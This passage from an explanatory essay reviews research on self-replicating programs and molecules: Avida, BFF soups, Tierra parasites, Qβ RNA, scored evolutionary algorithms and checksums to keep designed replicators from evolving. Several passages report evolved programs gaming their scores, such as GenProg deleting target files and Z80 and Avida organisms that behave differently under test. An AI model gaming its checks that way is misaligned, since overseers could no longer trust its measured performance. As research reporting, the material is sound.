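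According to the formula, each additional instruction's worth of necessary information makes the search 26 times longer, so a replicator that needed all 15 instructions exactly right would again take 50,000 years to find.

How much information a replicator needs depends on what the instructions do. Adami and LaBar point out that if a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in", replicators would be very easy to find. Avida goes part of the way towards this, since all 914 of the shortest replicators contain three instructions, supplied by its designers, that copy an instruction, set aside memory for the offspring, and split the offspring off. The proportions of instructions also matter. When Adami and LaBar drew instructions in the proportions found in the first 58 replicators, they found 14,495 replicators among a billion programs, but they would have found none if they had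 left out the splitting instruction.

The 914 replicators use two different methods of copying, and every series of single-instruction changes from one method to the other passes through a program that cannot replicate. In tests by C G and colleagues, only replicators using one of the methods evolved new abilities. If replicators are rare, the first to appear may therefore strongly influence what evolves later. The fittest soon displace the others when replicators are common. When all 914 started in the same population, one of the same three founded the winning lineage in about 65 per cent of 200 trials.

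### Random programs that overwrite one another

In Avida's searches, researchers generated each program afresh and tested it alone. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether replicators would form when random programs acted on one another. Their main experiments used BFF, a programming language with ten instructions. The instructions move two markers, called heads, along a string of bytes, raise or lower the byte under a head by one, copy a byte from one head to the other, and repeat code in a loop. A byte can take 256 values, and those that are not instructions do nothing when run.

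The experiment begins with a "soup" of 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs strings at random and does the following with each pair:

1. It joins the two strings end to end, making one of 128 bytes.
2. It runs the joined string as a program, starting at the left, until the program ends or has read 8,192 characters. The program and its data occupy the same bytes, so the program can overwrite either half.
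3. It cuts the string in the middle and returns both halves to the soup.

Nothing rewards copying, and no string enters or leaves the soup. In the default version, random mutation also alters bytes at a rate of 0.024 per cent.

One simple replicator that arose consists mainly of a loop that moves one head left, copies a byte to that head's position, and moves the other head right. The loop therefore reads the replicator forwards and writes it backwards into its neighbour. The reversed copy works as well as the original because the code is a palindrome.

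To find where a first replicator came from, the team labelled every byte in one run with its place and time of origin, and copied bytes kept their labels. The team traced the replicator to a single interaction at about epoch 2,354, when code copied from one string to another completed a working replicator. It could not handle zero bytes, and zeros spread through the soup for a period before a new family of replicators took over.

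Takeovers also showed up in a measure the team called high-order entropy. This is the information per byte when each byte in the soup is considered separately, minus the information per byte that remains after compression. Random bytes hold eight bits each and cannot be compressed, so they score about zero. A large soup made entirely of copies of one string of 64 different bytes would hold six bits per byte but compress to almost nothing, so it would score nearly six. A sudden rise therefore indicates that copies have filled the soup. The measure does not reveal replicators that appear and die out.

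Self-replicators took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs, some almost at once and others very late. Switching off mutation made little difference, and when the team also fixed the order of pairings in advance, replicators took over in about 50 per cent of runs. To check whether replicators had been present at the start, they stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found takeovers in only three. Chance losses do not explain this low number, because when the team planted one working replicator in each soup, it took over within 128 epochs 22 per cent of the time. They concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another.

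Replicators also arose in some other languages. In a version of Forth, a language that stores values on a stack and operates on the top of it, replicators took over within 1,000 epochs in nearly every run. A replicator in that version can be just one byte long. Replicators also arose in an emulation of the Z80, a commercial microprocessor.

Self-replicators did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and then jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. SUBLEQ can express any computation, and a replicator placed in the soup often took over quickly. But random soups stayed almost completely random through billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write took 60 bytes, and one in a modified version of the language took 25. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right,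 the odds against a random string would be about 10<sup>60</sup> to one. Some of the bytes can probably vary, so the true odds are better, though evidently not good enough for a replicator to appear. The team thinks length is critical but doubts that it is the only factor.

### Was the soup needed?

Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Luca Versari, revised the explanation. They could now detect a replicator without waiting for it to take over. Their detector places a program beside random bytes, runs the pair, places the resulting copy beside fresh random bytes, and repeats this for five generations. It does this in nine separate chains and checks whether enough of the same bytes survive in the same places. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) used the detector to compare the soup with randomly generated strings.

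| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random strings, using the mix of bytes the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random strings, with instructions making up half the bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 added to the favoured half | 94,000 |

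The byte 64 helps because it can start the two heads exactly one string's length apart, so a program is ready to copy itself into the same position in its neighbour.

The soup found replicators about six times faster than a random search with all byte values equally likely, but a random search with a well-chosen mix of byte values was much faster than the soup. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction between programs is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators. They also compared the soup with gradual mutation, because random search generates a new string each time, which changes far more bytes than an interaction does. When mutation changed one byte in 100 at each step, close to the soup's rate, finding a replicator took about 440 million tests with all byte values equally likely and about 990,000 with the best mix.

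The soup therefore did far better than blind mutation at a similar rate of change, but worse than searches that used the researchers' knowledge of the language. This result weakens the idea that interaction has a special creative power, but makes the appearance of replicators in BFF less surprising, since almost any process that keeps producing new strings will eventually produce a replicator. At one replicator per 29 million random strings, fewer than one in 200 starting soups would contain one, which fits how rarely replicators took over in the short runs of 2024. The two papers used somewhat different versions of BFF, so this comparison is rough.

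A further experiment tested whether replicators had to be assembled from smaller pieces that had already been copied. The researchers cancelled any interaction that joined copied pieces beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, a little more slowly under the tightest ordinary limits, but they did not take over. Even when the researchers forbade all copying during the search, so that programs could change only by raising or lowering bytes, 40 per cent of very long runs produced a replicator. A process that alters each string independently can produce a replicator but cannot fill the soup with its descendants, because that requires strings to write on one another. Replicators can therefore appear, which is the first step of the claim, in a world where the better copiers do not spread, which is the third.

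### Is universal computation enough?

SUBLEQ shows that replicators can be possible in a medium and still fail to appear. In other media they are impossible, including some that can carry out any computation. Smith argued in the late 1960s that the ability to carry out any computation is sufficient for self-reproduction, according to Sipper's 1998 overview, *Fifty Years of Research on Self-Replication*. Cotler and colleagues built a counterexample, a cellular automaton in which computing heads cannot pass information to each other. They explain that the basic rule of Smith's one-dimensional automaton already did the copying, whereas in theirs a pattern would have to do it.

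Their theorem distinguishes two kinds of universality. An automaton is locally universal if some bounded region of it can run any computation, with the region growing as the computation needs more memory. It is globally universal if it can imitate every other automaton of the same dimension across its whole extent. Of the two, only global universality guarantees self-replication, because a globally universal automaton can imitate one that contains replicators. An automaton can support universal self-replicators, which can carry out any computation as well as copy themselves, without being globally universal. Some reversible automata, which can run backwards as well as forwards, are examples. They are not globally universal because they cannot imitate an automaton that destroys information about its past.

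Quines exist in any language with full computing power, but they don't refute this claim because a quine copies only its text. Likewise, in the automaton without self-replication, a head could copy marks on the row of cells but could not make another head.

Yin (2026), in *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram*, surveyed a family of 262,144 simple cellular automata, in which a cell's next state depends on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Patterns multiplied under 7.69 per cent of the rules. Under a stricter test, which also disturbed the patterns to check that they caused the copies, the estimated share fell to 1.56 per cent. Replication therefore does not depend on one carefully chosen rule, though most rules do not produce it.

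### How much did the experimenters supply?

The obstacle that Cotler and colleagues identified does not arise in the program soups, because the interpreter, the software that runs the programs, is available to every string. They describe it as doing the work of von Neumann's constructor. A BFF program only has to copy its text into a neighbour to reproduce, since the interpreter will run the copy. The interpreter never breaks or wears out, and no replicator has to build or maintain it. A living cell has to make its own machinery for reading genes, so the appearance of BFF replicators is weak evidence about how easily something comparable to a cell could arise.

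The copy instruction helps too, because it puts much of what a replicator needs into a single byte. SUBLEQ has no such instruction, which is the most likely reason its replicators are so long. Replicators can also be very simple. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an experiment by Walter Fontana in which random functions took one another as inputs, and the whole population often converged on the function that returns its input unchanged. This function counts as a replicator because it returns a copy of itself when given one, but Fontana excluded it from some experiments as too trivial.

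The Z80 result is the best answer to the suspicion that the researchers built replication into their languages, because engineers designed that chip for ordinary computing. But its instruction set includes commands that copy whole blocks of memory, and later replicators in the soup used them. The experimenters also made every memory address wrap around within the 32 bytes of a joined pair, so that random programs could not fail by reaching outside it. They started the emulator's stack, a store for temporary values, at the end of the pair, which gave the first program an easy way to write into the second.

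Small changes to such arrangements can determine whether replicators appear. *Computational Life* also tried versions of its Forth language on a single long string instead of separate pairs. Two versions adapted from the paired experiment produced no replicators unless someone planted one, although another set of instructions did. *Computational Evolution*, a blog post about repeating the BFF experiment, reports that no replicators appeared when execution began at a random point in the joined string, or when both programs ran at once in alternating steps. They did appear when every program came first once per round, so the unfairness of the original pairing is not needed for replicators to appear.

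Programs in BFF don't need to obtain energy to run. Every pair can use thousands of processing steps whatever it did before, so a random string that achieves nothing can use as many steps as a replicator. In the early system Coreworld, programs had to draw on a limited local supply of energy to run their instructions. Replicators of two instructions still often took over. A more complex replicator that the experimenters planted died out because its own copying errors destroyed it.

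Replicators don't need constant mixing, although it gives them a stream of new strings to overwrite. They still emerged when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues arranged 32,400 programs on a grid and let each interact only with others nearby. They spread more slowly on the grid, in a time proportional to the length of its sides, whereas in a well-mixed soup the time grows only with the logarithm of the population.

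Every soup needs a way for one program to write over another. Greenbaum and Pargellis (2017), in *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World*, list the lack of write protection among Amoeba's significant features. An ordinary operating system normally prevents programs from altering each other's memory, and it does not run random bytes. The soups therefore give little reason to expect replicators to arise by accident on everyday computers. Their appearance there depends mainly on people, or software people have made, writing programs that copy themselves.

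## What has selection done to replicators in experiments?

The third step of the claim is that better copiers come to dominate. If this process also makes replicators self-serving, a population should lose abilities that don't help its members copy themselves. Researchers have tested this prediction on molecules in test tubes and on populations of programs.

### Viral RNA in a test tube

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. In a bacterium, the RNA needs genes for the virus's coat and for part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies the RNA. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman at the University of Illinois made those genes unnecessary by putting the RNA in a tube with purified replicase and the building blocks of new RNA. They wanted to know what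 would happen to the RNA if it only had to multiply as fast as possible.

The first reaction ran for 20 minutes. The team then moved 8 per cent of the mixture into a tube of fresh enzyme and building blocks, and made 74 such transfers. Variants that multiplied faster made up a larger share of each sample, without anyone picking out particular molecules. To keep favouring the fastest, the team shortened the reactions in stages to 5 minutes.

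The new RNA could no longer produce infectious virus after the fourth transfer, while reactions still lasted 20 minutes. By the ninth transfer, shorter molecules had replaced the original. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. The final variant produced RNA 2.6 times as fast as the original, measured by mass. Since each molecule was 17 per cent as long, the number of molecules grew about 15 times as fast.

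*The fundamental units, processes and patterns of evolution* describes these experiments as apparently the first direct proof that error-prone replication necessarily leads to evolution. They clearly show selection for copying at the expense of other functions. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final variant had lost all three of the original genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. The genes were unnecessary for copying in the tube only because the researchers supplied the replicase. In a bacterium with no other source of replicase, the variant would have left no copies.

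Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, selected RNA variants under other conditions. In one experiment, they cut the supply of one building block to a hundredth of the usual amount. An earlier fast-copying variant doubled every 1.81 minutes in this mixture, while a variant selected for scarce supplies doubled every 1.16 minutes. The two had about the same length and composition, so the improvement must have come from a subtler change. They also selected a variant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes and its parent every 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so selection had improved copying under the conditions of the experiment but not under all conditions.

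### Parasites in Tierra

The viral RNA depended on an outside enzyme. The ecologist Thomas Ray wanted organisms that carried their own copying instructions, and in the early 1990s he built Tierra, a simulated computer to run them. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes how he started each run with a single hand-written program that could only copy itself. The program was 80 instructions long, and the memory had room for about 60,000.

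Tierra gives every program small slices of processor time in turn and introduces random errors. When memory is about 80 per cent full, Tierra starts deleting programs, usually the oldest and those that cause the most errors. A program can write only in its own memory and in the block it has reserved for its offspring, so it cannot overwrite its neighbours, unlike programs in a random soup. But it can read a neighbour's code and run it.

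Programs in Tierra find a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a short pattern that marks it. In one case, a single mutation changed the pattern at the start of the copying routine into the one that marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore calculated its length as 45 instructions and copied only its first 45 into its offspring, leaving out the copying routine. When one of these offspring searched for the routine, it found and ran a neighbour's, which made it a parasite.

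Ray describes the following sequence, which took about a billion executed instructions.

| Type of program | Length in instructions | How it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Ran its own copying routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Ran a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Ran its own routine; 45-instruction parasites died out beside it |
| New parasite | 51 | Could persist beside resistant hosts |
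| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Ran its own routine, and took over the processors of parasites that tried to use it |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Could reproduce only next to similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Sat between social programs and captured the processor as one passed it to the next |

The hyper-parasite's code replaced the location and length stored in a parasite's processor with its own, so from then on the processor made copies of the hyper-parasite. This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, whose social programs could rely on similar neighbours. Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that he had no idea these types would appear.

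Which replicator copied itself best often depended on which others were present. A 45-instruction parasite had less code to copy than its 80-instruction host, but it needed a host within a few hundred instructions. When hosts became scarce, most parasites failed to reproduce and died, and the hosts recovered. Parasites could also preserve variety. When Ray switched off mutation and put programs of 20 different lengths together, only the eight shortest lengths survived. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's.

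Selection's effect on program length in Tierra depended on how the system divided processor time. When every program received an equal slice, short programs had the advantage because they finished copying sooner. The shortest that could still reproduce alone had 22 instructions and needed 146 processor steps to make a copy, compared with the ancestor's 839. When longer programs received proportionally more time, populations stayed near 80 instructions for long periods and then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800. When Ray favoured long programs still further, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

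Faster copying sometimes required more intricate code. The ancestor's copying loop used some of its steps to check whether it had finished and to return to the start. In one long run, a 36-instruction descendant copied three instructions on each pass through the loop, a technique human programmers also use. This reduced the number of steps per copied instruction from ten to six. In Thearling and Ray (1994), *Evolving Multi-cellular Artificial Life*, natural selection led programs to run more of their code in parallel. Ofria, Adami and colleagues studied a similar change in Avida, starting with an ancestor that ran one instruction at a time and could only reproduce.

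Populations often died out when copying errors caused mutations in every individual, or every second individual, in each generation. Efficiency improved fastest at one mutation per four individuals, just below the rates that often led to extinction.

### When a score decides who reproduces

Unlike Tierra, which did not score its programs, the evolutionary algorithms that engineers use to find designs score every candidate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) explains that the designer writes the scoring formula. The algorithm then copies the high scorers, makes random changes to the copies, and scores the new candidates. Researchers call the formula a fitness function, although it measures how well a candidate meets the designer's goal and affects the number of copies only because the algorithm uses it to choose which candidates to copy.

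The process is automated breeding. The candidates contain no copying code, so they cannot become better at copying themselves. Normally, a variant leaves more copies only by scoring higher. Selection therefore raises the score the computer calculates, which may not match what the designer intended.

In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk. He scored them on their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies instead of legs and gained speed by falling over. Some turned somersaults to go further. Sims stopped this by letting each body settle before measuring its speed.

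GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, had to fix a program that sorted numbers. The test checked only whether the output was in order, so a "repair" that always returned an empty list passed. In another experiment, GenProg's candidates had to match target answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave perfect scores to it and the rest of its generation. Because they all had the same score, the deletion gave that candidate no advantage over the others from then on.

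Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often scores fail. But the anecdotes show that a breeder who controls reproduction may still not get the intended result. The breeder can then change the score, which eventually produced working repairs in the GenProg cases.

Some systems combine self-copying with a score. Nils Aall Barricelli's number patterns could already multiply when he made them compete at a game called TacTix. According to Ashford and colleagues, when two patterns were about to reproduce into the same place, they played each other and only the winner reproduced. Over time, the patterns' strategies improved.

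Avida rewards organisms with extra processor time for carrying out logic operations on the numbers they receive, which lets them copy themselves faster. Suppose that the code for one of these tasks makes a program 10 per cent longer but doubles its processor time. The program then copies itself about 1.8 times as fast, so selection favours the task. If the researchers withdraw the reward, the extra code only slows copying. Lehman and colleagues report that organisms in one Avida experiment came to behave differently under test than in the main population.

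### Programs that had to copy and calculate

Avida experiments usually begin with a working replicator. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copying and a useful skill could develop together from random bytes. It used an emulated Z80 processor, on which replicators had already arisen in random soups.

The experiment began with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes, spread over 32 grids. Each grid had its own arithmetic task, which was to take a whole number n from 0 to 15 and return the value of a formula, such as 2n or n² + n. The Z80 has no instruction for multiplication, so the harder formulas required loops. Each epoch had four stages:

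1. The computer replaces one byte, chosen at random, in about one program in 64.
2. It selects programs and runs each one alone on three different inputs. A program passes if all three answers are right.
3. A program that fails has a 0.3 probability of interacting with a partner. For one that passes, the probability is 1 − Ck/512, where k is the average number of steps it used in the test and C, normally 0.3, sets the cost of running time.
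4. The computer joins each program that is to interact to its partner and runs the pair as in the BFF soup. The partner is usually a neighbour, but 5 per cent of the time it can come from any grid.

A program that uses all 512 permitted steps to pass therefore has a 0.7 probability of interacting, and one that uses 50 steps has a probability of about 0.97. Passing gives the program more chances to run beside a partner, but the program reproduces only if its code then writes itself over that partner.

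Replication and arithmetic both developed consistently over a million epochs, but the first replicators to spread were bad for arithmetic. They copied themselves two bytes at a time without a loop, so their copying code filled all 32 bytes. They dominated for a time and displaced programs that could calculate, so the number of solved tasks fell.

A more compact replicator later took over. It used LDIR, one of the Z80's block-copying instructions, and a working version needed only four bytes. That left 28 bytes for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks recovered and then grew. The compact replicator also tolerated mutations better because most mutations fell outside its copying code.

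When Cicala and colleagues removed the tasks, LDIR replicators still took over, but more slowly, even though every selected program could then interact. The team also disabled LDIR and two related instructions, leaving one that copies a single byte. Replicators that used this instruction in a loop then took over, but they did so consistently only in populations with tasks. Without tasks, the takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

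Raising the penalty on running time, which applied only to the test, made programs use fewer steps there, mostly because they acquired an instruction to halt once they had the answer. In a minority of runs, some programs halted during the test but not when paired with a partner. They could do this because the location that held the input was always zero during pairing but was zero in only one in 16 test inputs. Some programs used the same difference to skip their copying code during the test, which saved 32 to 46 steps. These programs reduced their penalty without copying less.

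In a control experiment, the computer did the copying by replacing the partner with an exact copy of the first program. On average, more than 96 per cent of these runs solved each of the tasks involving n², compared with about 50 to 60 per cent when programs had to copy themselves. For tasks involving n³, 21 to 31 per cent of the control runs succeeded, compared with 4 to 7 per cent of the self-copying runs. In the self-copying programs, the copying code took up space and copying errors damaged working solutions. Someone who wants programs that are good at a task therefore has a practical reason to keep the copying outside them. The self-copying populations reached their solutions by more varied routes, but this did not help them solve more tasks.

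### Language models as the source of variation

Random changes usually damage a program, but a language model can suggest changes that are more likely to work. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used one to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors share a block of memory and compete to crash each other. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that organisms must keep adapting just to keep up with evolving rivals.

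The team gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model from 2025, the code of a warrior and asked for a modified version that might perform better. At each moment of a battle, the surviving warriors split a fixed number of points, so a warrior scored well by lasting a long time and eliminating others. The system grouped warriors by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept only the highest scorer in each group for further changes.

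An imposed score determines which warrior programs breed, even though the programs fight one another. Some warriors copy themselves around the memory as a tactic, but those copies do not enter the next round, so copying within a battle helps a warrior's lineage only if it raises the warrior's score.

The first experiment evolved warriors against each of 294 human-written warriors separately, with 1,000 attempted improvements per opponent. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human-written ones, but most had adapted to a particular opponent, and a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent on average.

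In the second experiment, each new warrior had to fight the winners of earlier rounds. Over 96 independent runs, warriors became better on average against human-written opponents they had not met before. One warrior beat about 80 per cent of these opponents. Warriors from different runs also became more alike in how they performed against different opponents, while their code stayed as varied as before. This convergence in performance was weak and showed up only across many runs.

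The language model supplied better variation, but the scoring and the choice of opponents still determined what kind of warrior evolved. *Digital Red Queen* therefore shows that programs can evolve without depending on lucky random changes, a major obstacle for earlier systems, but not that they can evolve outside the experimenter's control.

### Why digital evolution stalls

Most artificial populations eventually stop producing new kinds of complexity. In Tierra, runs that favoured short programs reached a minimum length and stayed there. In 1997, Mark Bedau and colleagues compared a similar system with the fossil record and did not find the continuing innovation seen in nature. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's organisms and found no growth. Selection can continue after such a stall, since efficient copiers still displace worse ones as mutations arise, but the population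 stops acquiring substantially new abilities.

One explanation is that these worlds offer too little to adapt to. Tierra's memory is uniform, and its programs need only processor time and space. Ray hoped that the organisms would make up for this, because each new adaptation changes the conditions for the others. The succession of parasites and hosts partly supports him, but it did not continue indefinitely. Ashford and colleagues recount that Barricelli sustained change for longer when he applied different rules in different parts of his world.

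Selection for speed can also remove the material from which new functions might develop. The Qβ RNA lost all three of its genes, and Tierra's programs shrank when they all received equal time. But this loss cannot fully explain why evolution levelled off in Tierra, because it also did so when longer programs were not penalized. Those programs grew to between 400 and 800 instructions and were still in roughly that range at the end of the longest runs.

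Populations can also get stuck on a design that no small change improves. Some of Ray's runs stopped at 27 or 30 instructions, although another reached 22. The Z80 experiment had a similar problem. When Cicala and colleagues devoted the whole population to a single task, it solved only the simpler formulas, and giving partial credit for near misses did not help significantly. When they divided the same total population among 32 tasks and allowed a little exchange between the grids, programs solved much harder formulas, because solutions to easy tasks spread to other grids and served as starting points there. With no exchange, the grids solved only formulas without powers of n, and too much exchange also reduced success on the harder tasks.

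Program length also limits what can evolve, though it can be hard to tell where that limit lies. Cicala and colleagues suggested that evolution was restricted by the 32-byte program length and the lack of any way for programs to work together. But when they doubled the number of grids and added harder tasks, a 32-byte program evolved that could calculate n⁶ + n² + n.

Change also slowed in *Digital Red Queen*, where warriors' performance varied less from one round to the next. This is partly because of the design, since the more past winners a new warrior has to face, the less difference each additional one makes. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting many warriors evolve at the same time, so that old opponents would change too. It is not yet known whether that would keep producing new strategies.

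## Can a replicator be built so that it does not evolve?

The viral RNA in the test tubes and the programs in Tierra evolved because some copies contained errors. The second step of the claim assumes that such heritable differences will always arise. If an engineer could prevent them, the replicator would multiply without evolving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that a replicator can be built so that it does not evolve. He was answering Perry Metzger, who thought that ending natural selection would be "like trying to get rid of gravitation" because selection pressure exists wherever resources are scarce and competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky replied that the pressure may be too weak to matter. If the members of a population hardly differ, the covariance between a trait and reproduction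 in the Price equation is tiny, even when the trait predicts reproduction perfectly. Offspring may also inherit too little from their parents. Corporations, for example, compete and occasionally produce spin-offs, but a spin-off resembles its parent too little for selection to accumulate over many generations.

Yudkowsky imagines a molecular machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a variant that needs only 999.99999 seconds. If the variant began as 1 per cent of the population, it would need about 660 million doublings, or 21,000 years, to reach half. But after 266 doublings, or three days, a single machine would have more descendants than there are atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10<sup>80</sup>. Growth would therefore stop long before the variant had gained noticeably, after which selection could continue only as machines died and others replaced them. This limit gives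 less protection against selection in software, because computers delete programs and start new ones all the time.

### Do random changes break designed machines?

Designers can keep variation low by making sure that altered copies don't work. Futurismic's *Intelligent design vs. natural selection* summarises nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler's argument that a system can evolve only if it regularly tolerates, and sometimes benefits from, small uncoordinated changes. Evolution requires this because each altered version has to work and remain competitive. Human designs need not meet this condition, because engineers can change many parts at once and the intermediate versions only have to make sense as ideas.

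Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote Drexler's conclusion that a self-replicator need not be able to evolve, and that building one that can would be "a distinct and challenging goal". Von Neumann, who wanted his machine to be able to evolve, recommended that its description list the steps of construction instead of the parts and their positions. Changing an early step can then transform the whole machine, while changing a late one only adjusts a detail, so mutations can have large or small effects. For safety, Freitas and Merkle suggest instead giving the replicator a blueprint of its parts and not making it able to build every kind of machine.

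In reply to Drexler, Foresight Institute's *Organic vs machine evolution* gives another reason why the form of the description matters. Replacing a quarter-inch pipe with a half-inch one also requires new fittings, valves and supports, and ten matching mutations are very unlikely to occur together. But if a compressed description sets all these sizes with a single value, one mutation can change them all. A machine that fails when any one part changes on its own could therefore still evolve.

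Ordinary software can also tolerate many random changes. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs and then ran each program's tests. On average, 36.8 per cent of the changes did not affect the results, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2 per cent. For example, swapping two steps that can run in either order changes the code but not the output. The researchers also planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 altered versions of each that still passed the available tests. In eight of the programs, at least one altered version fixed the bug. Rearranging or removing whole pieces of working code is less disruptive than corrupting individual bits, which may be why Farmer and Belin found that random changes to computer viruses almost always broke them.

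Neural networks can survive corrupted bits as well. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes a test on OPT-125M, a small language model, in which researchers flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of its weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Only 26 of 500 trials ended in catastrophic failure, and in most the model performed almost normally. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) reports that in one common number format, errors in particular exponent bits, which set the scale of a number, do the most harm. Tolerating damage is only half of Drexler's condition, since some changes must also be improvements, but it does mean that random errors can't be relied on to disable an AI model.

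### Checking every copy

Engineers can discard altered copies before they run, so they don't have to rely on brittleness. A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a file, and a good one changes completely when any part of the file changes. The designer records the checksum of the approved code. A device then calculates the checksum of each new copy and compares it with the recorded one. Freitas and Merkle describe the checksum as an activation key, so that if it is wrong, construction halts, or the faulty machine marks itself for disposal or destroys itself.

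A 256-bit checksum has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup>, so a random corruption has about a 1 in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of matching the expected checksum and going undetected. A population producing a billion corrupted copies per second would take about 30 trillion years to produce 10<sup>30</sup> of them, and the expected number of undetected errors among them would be about 10<sup>−47</sup>.

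This figure assumes that the check always runs properly, and real equipment is much less reliable. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a six-month study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, in which about one byte in a billion was permanently corrupted. It also cites a study of 1.53 million disk drives that recorded more than 400,000 checksum mismatches over 41 months. The disk controllers missed 30,000 of these, which only a later scan found.

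Suppose that one copy in a million contains an error and that the checking device fails once in a billion uses. One copy in 10<sup>15</sup> would then be both corrupted and accepted, so 10<sup>30</sup> copies would include about 10<sup>15</sup> of them. A second, equally reliable check would reduce the expected number to a million, and a third would reduce it to one thousandth. These figures assume that the checks fail independently, so they must not share a flaw. The practical limit is therefore the reliability and independence of the checking equipment, and a longer checksum would make almost no difference.

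Encryption adds a further barrier. The Foresight Guidelines, a set of safety rules for nanotechnology from about 2000 whose text Freitas and Merkle reproduce, recommend encrypting a replicator's instructions so that any copying error randomises the blueprint. A corrupted copy that passed the checks would then almost certainly be useless. Schulte and colleagues found that ordinary code, by contrast, often still works after a small error. A stricter arrangement keeps the instructions outside the replicators and broadcasts them when needed, so a machine has no copy of its own to pass on.

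### Errors that bypass the check

Some physical faults can spread without altering the code. The offspring of von Neumann's machine did not inherit its lengthened arm, but Chris Phoenix, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, points out that a badly made robot arm might tend to build arms with the same defect. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. He doubts that they would help a machine reproduce enough to drive much evolution, and the tiny speed advantage in his example comes from a fault of this kind. That is plausible for faults in a precisely built arm, though it depends on the design. (Some writers go further and argue that physical hardware will always bring variation back eventually.)

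A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a more troubling objection. Yudkowsky had listed the conditions under which selection builds complex adaptations, including substantial variation, accurate inheritance and many generations. The commenter replied that a single mutation could do great damage without building anything complex. For example, tiny robots might be designed to replicate until a separate circuit stops them. If one robot's code changes so that its offspring lack a working circuit, they will keep multiplying after all the others have stopped. A working checksum in the parent would almost certainly catch that change, so the designer has to make sure that no single fault can disable both the stop circuit and the check.

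Perfect copying prevents new variants from arising within a lineage, but selection can still act between lineages that differed from the start. If two companies release different replicators and each copies itself exactly, the faster one will come to outnumber the other, as in the replicator dynamics.

A checksum can't stop a replicator from evolving if copies don't have to pass it. Someone who obtains the code can remove the check and release the altered version, whose descendants can then vary. The check can also preserve an error that was already present when the approved value was recorded. *TrainSDC* (2026) studies hardware faults that corrupt a language model during training without any error signal, and cites an estimate from the team behind Google's Gemini models that such faults could affect training every one to two weeks. Some of the damage persists, so a checksum taken at the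 end of training would preserve it.

### How bodies restrain their cells

Animals have faced a similar problem for hundreds of millions of years. A human body contains tens of trillions of cells that descend from one fertilised egg, and a cell line that divided without restraint could spread to the detriment of the rest. Freitas and Merkle quote the biologist Hoenigsberg, who argues that animals could evolve only once they had ways to control cells that replicate more by failing to perform their functions in the body.

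A separate germ line confines a mutation in a liver or skin cell to a single body. Most human body cells can also divide only a limited number of times. Each division shortens the telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of the chromosomes, and the cells stop dividing after roughly 50 divisions. This limit gives a cell line less opportunity to collect mutations. The Foresight Guidelines suggest programmed termination dates as a similar limit for machines.

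Cancer develops when a line of cells acquires mutations that disable several restraints. Most human cancers, for instance, switch on telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres, which allows their cells to divide indefinitely. Selection makes further failures more likely, because a cell that escapes one restraint leaves more descendants, and another restraint can fail in any of them. A restraint that works in nearly every cell may therefore not be enough.

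The separation of the germ line usually holds even after the other restraints have failed, so the cancer dies with its host. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, however, some cancers are contagious. Their living cells pass from one animal to another and have become independent lineages that outlive the bodies they came from.

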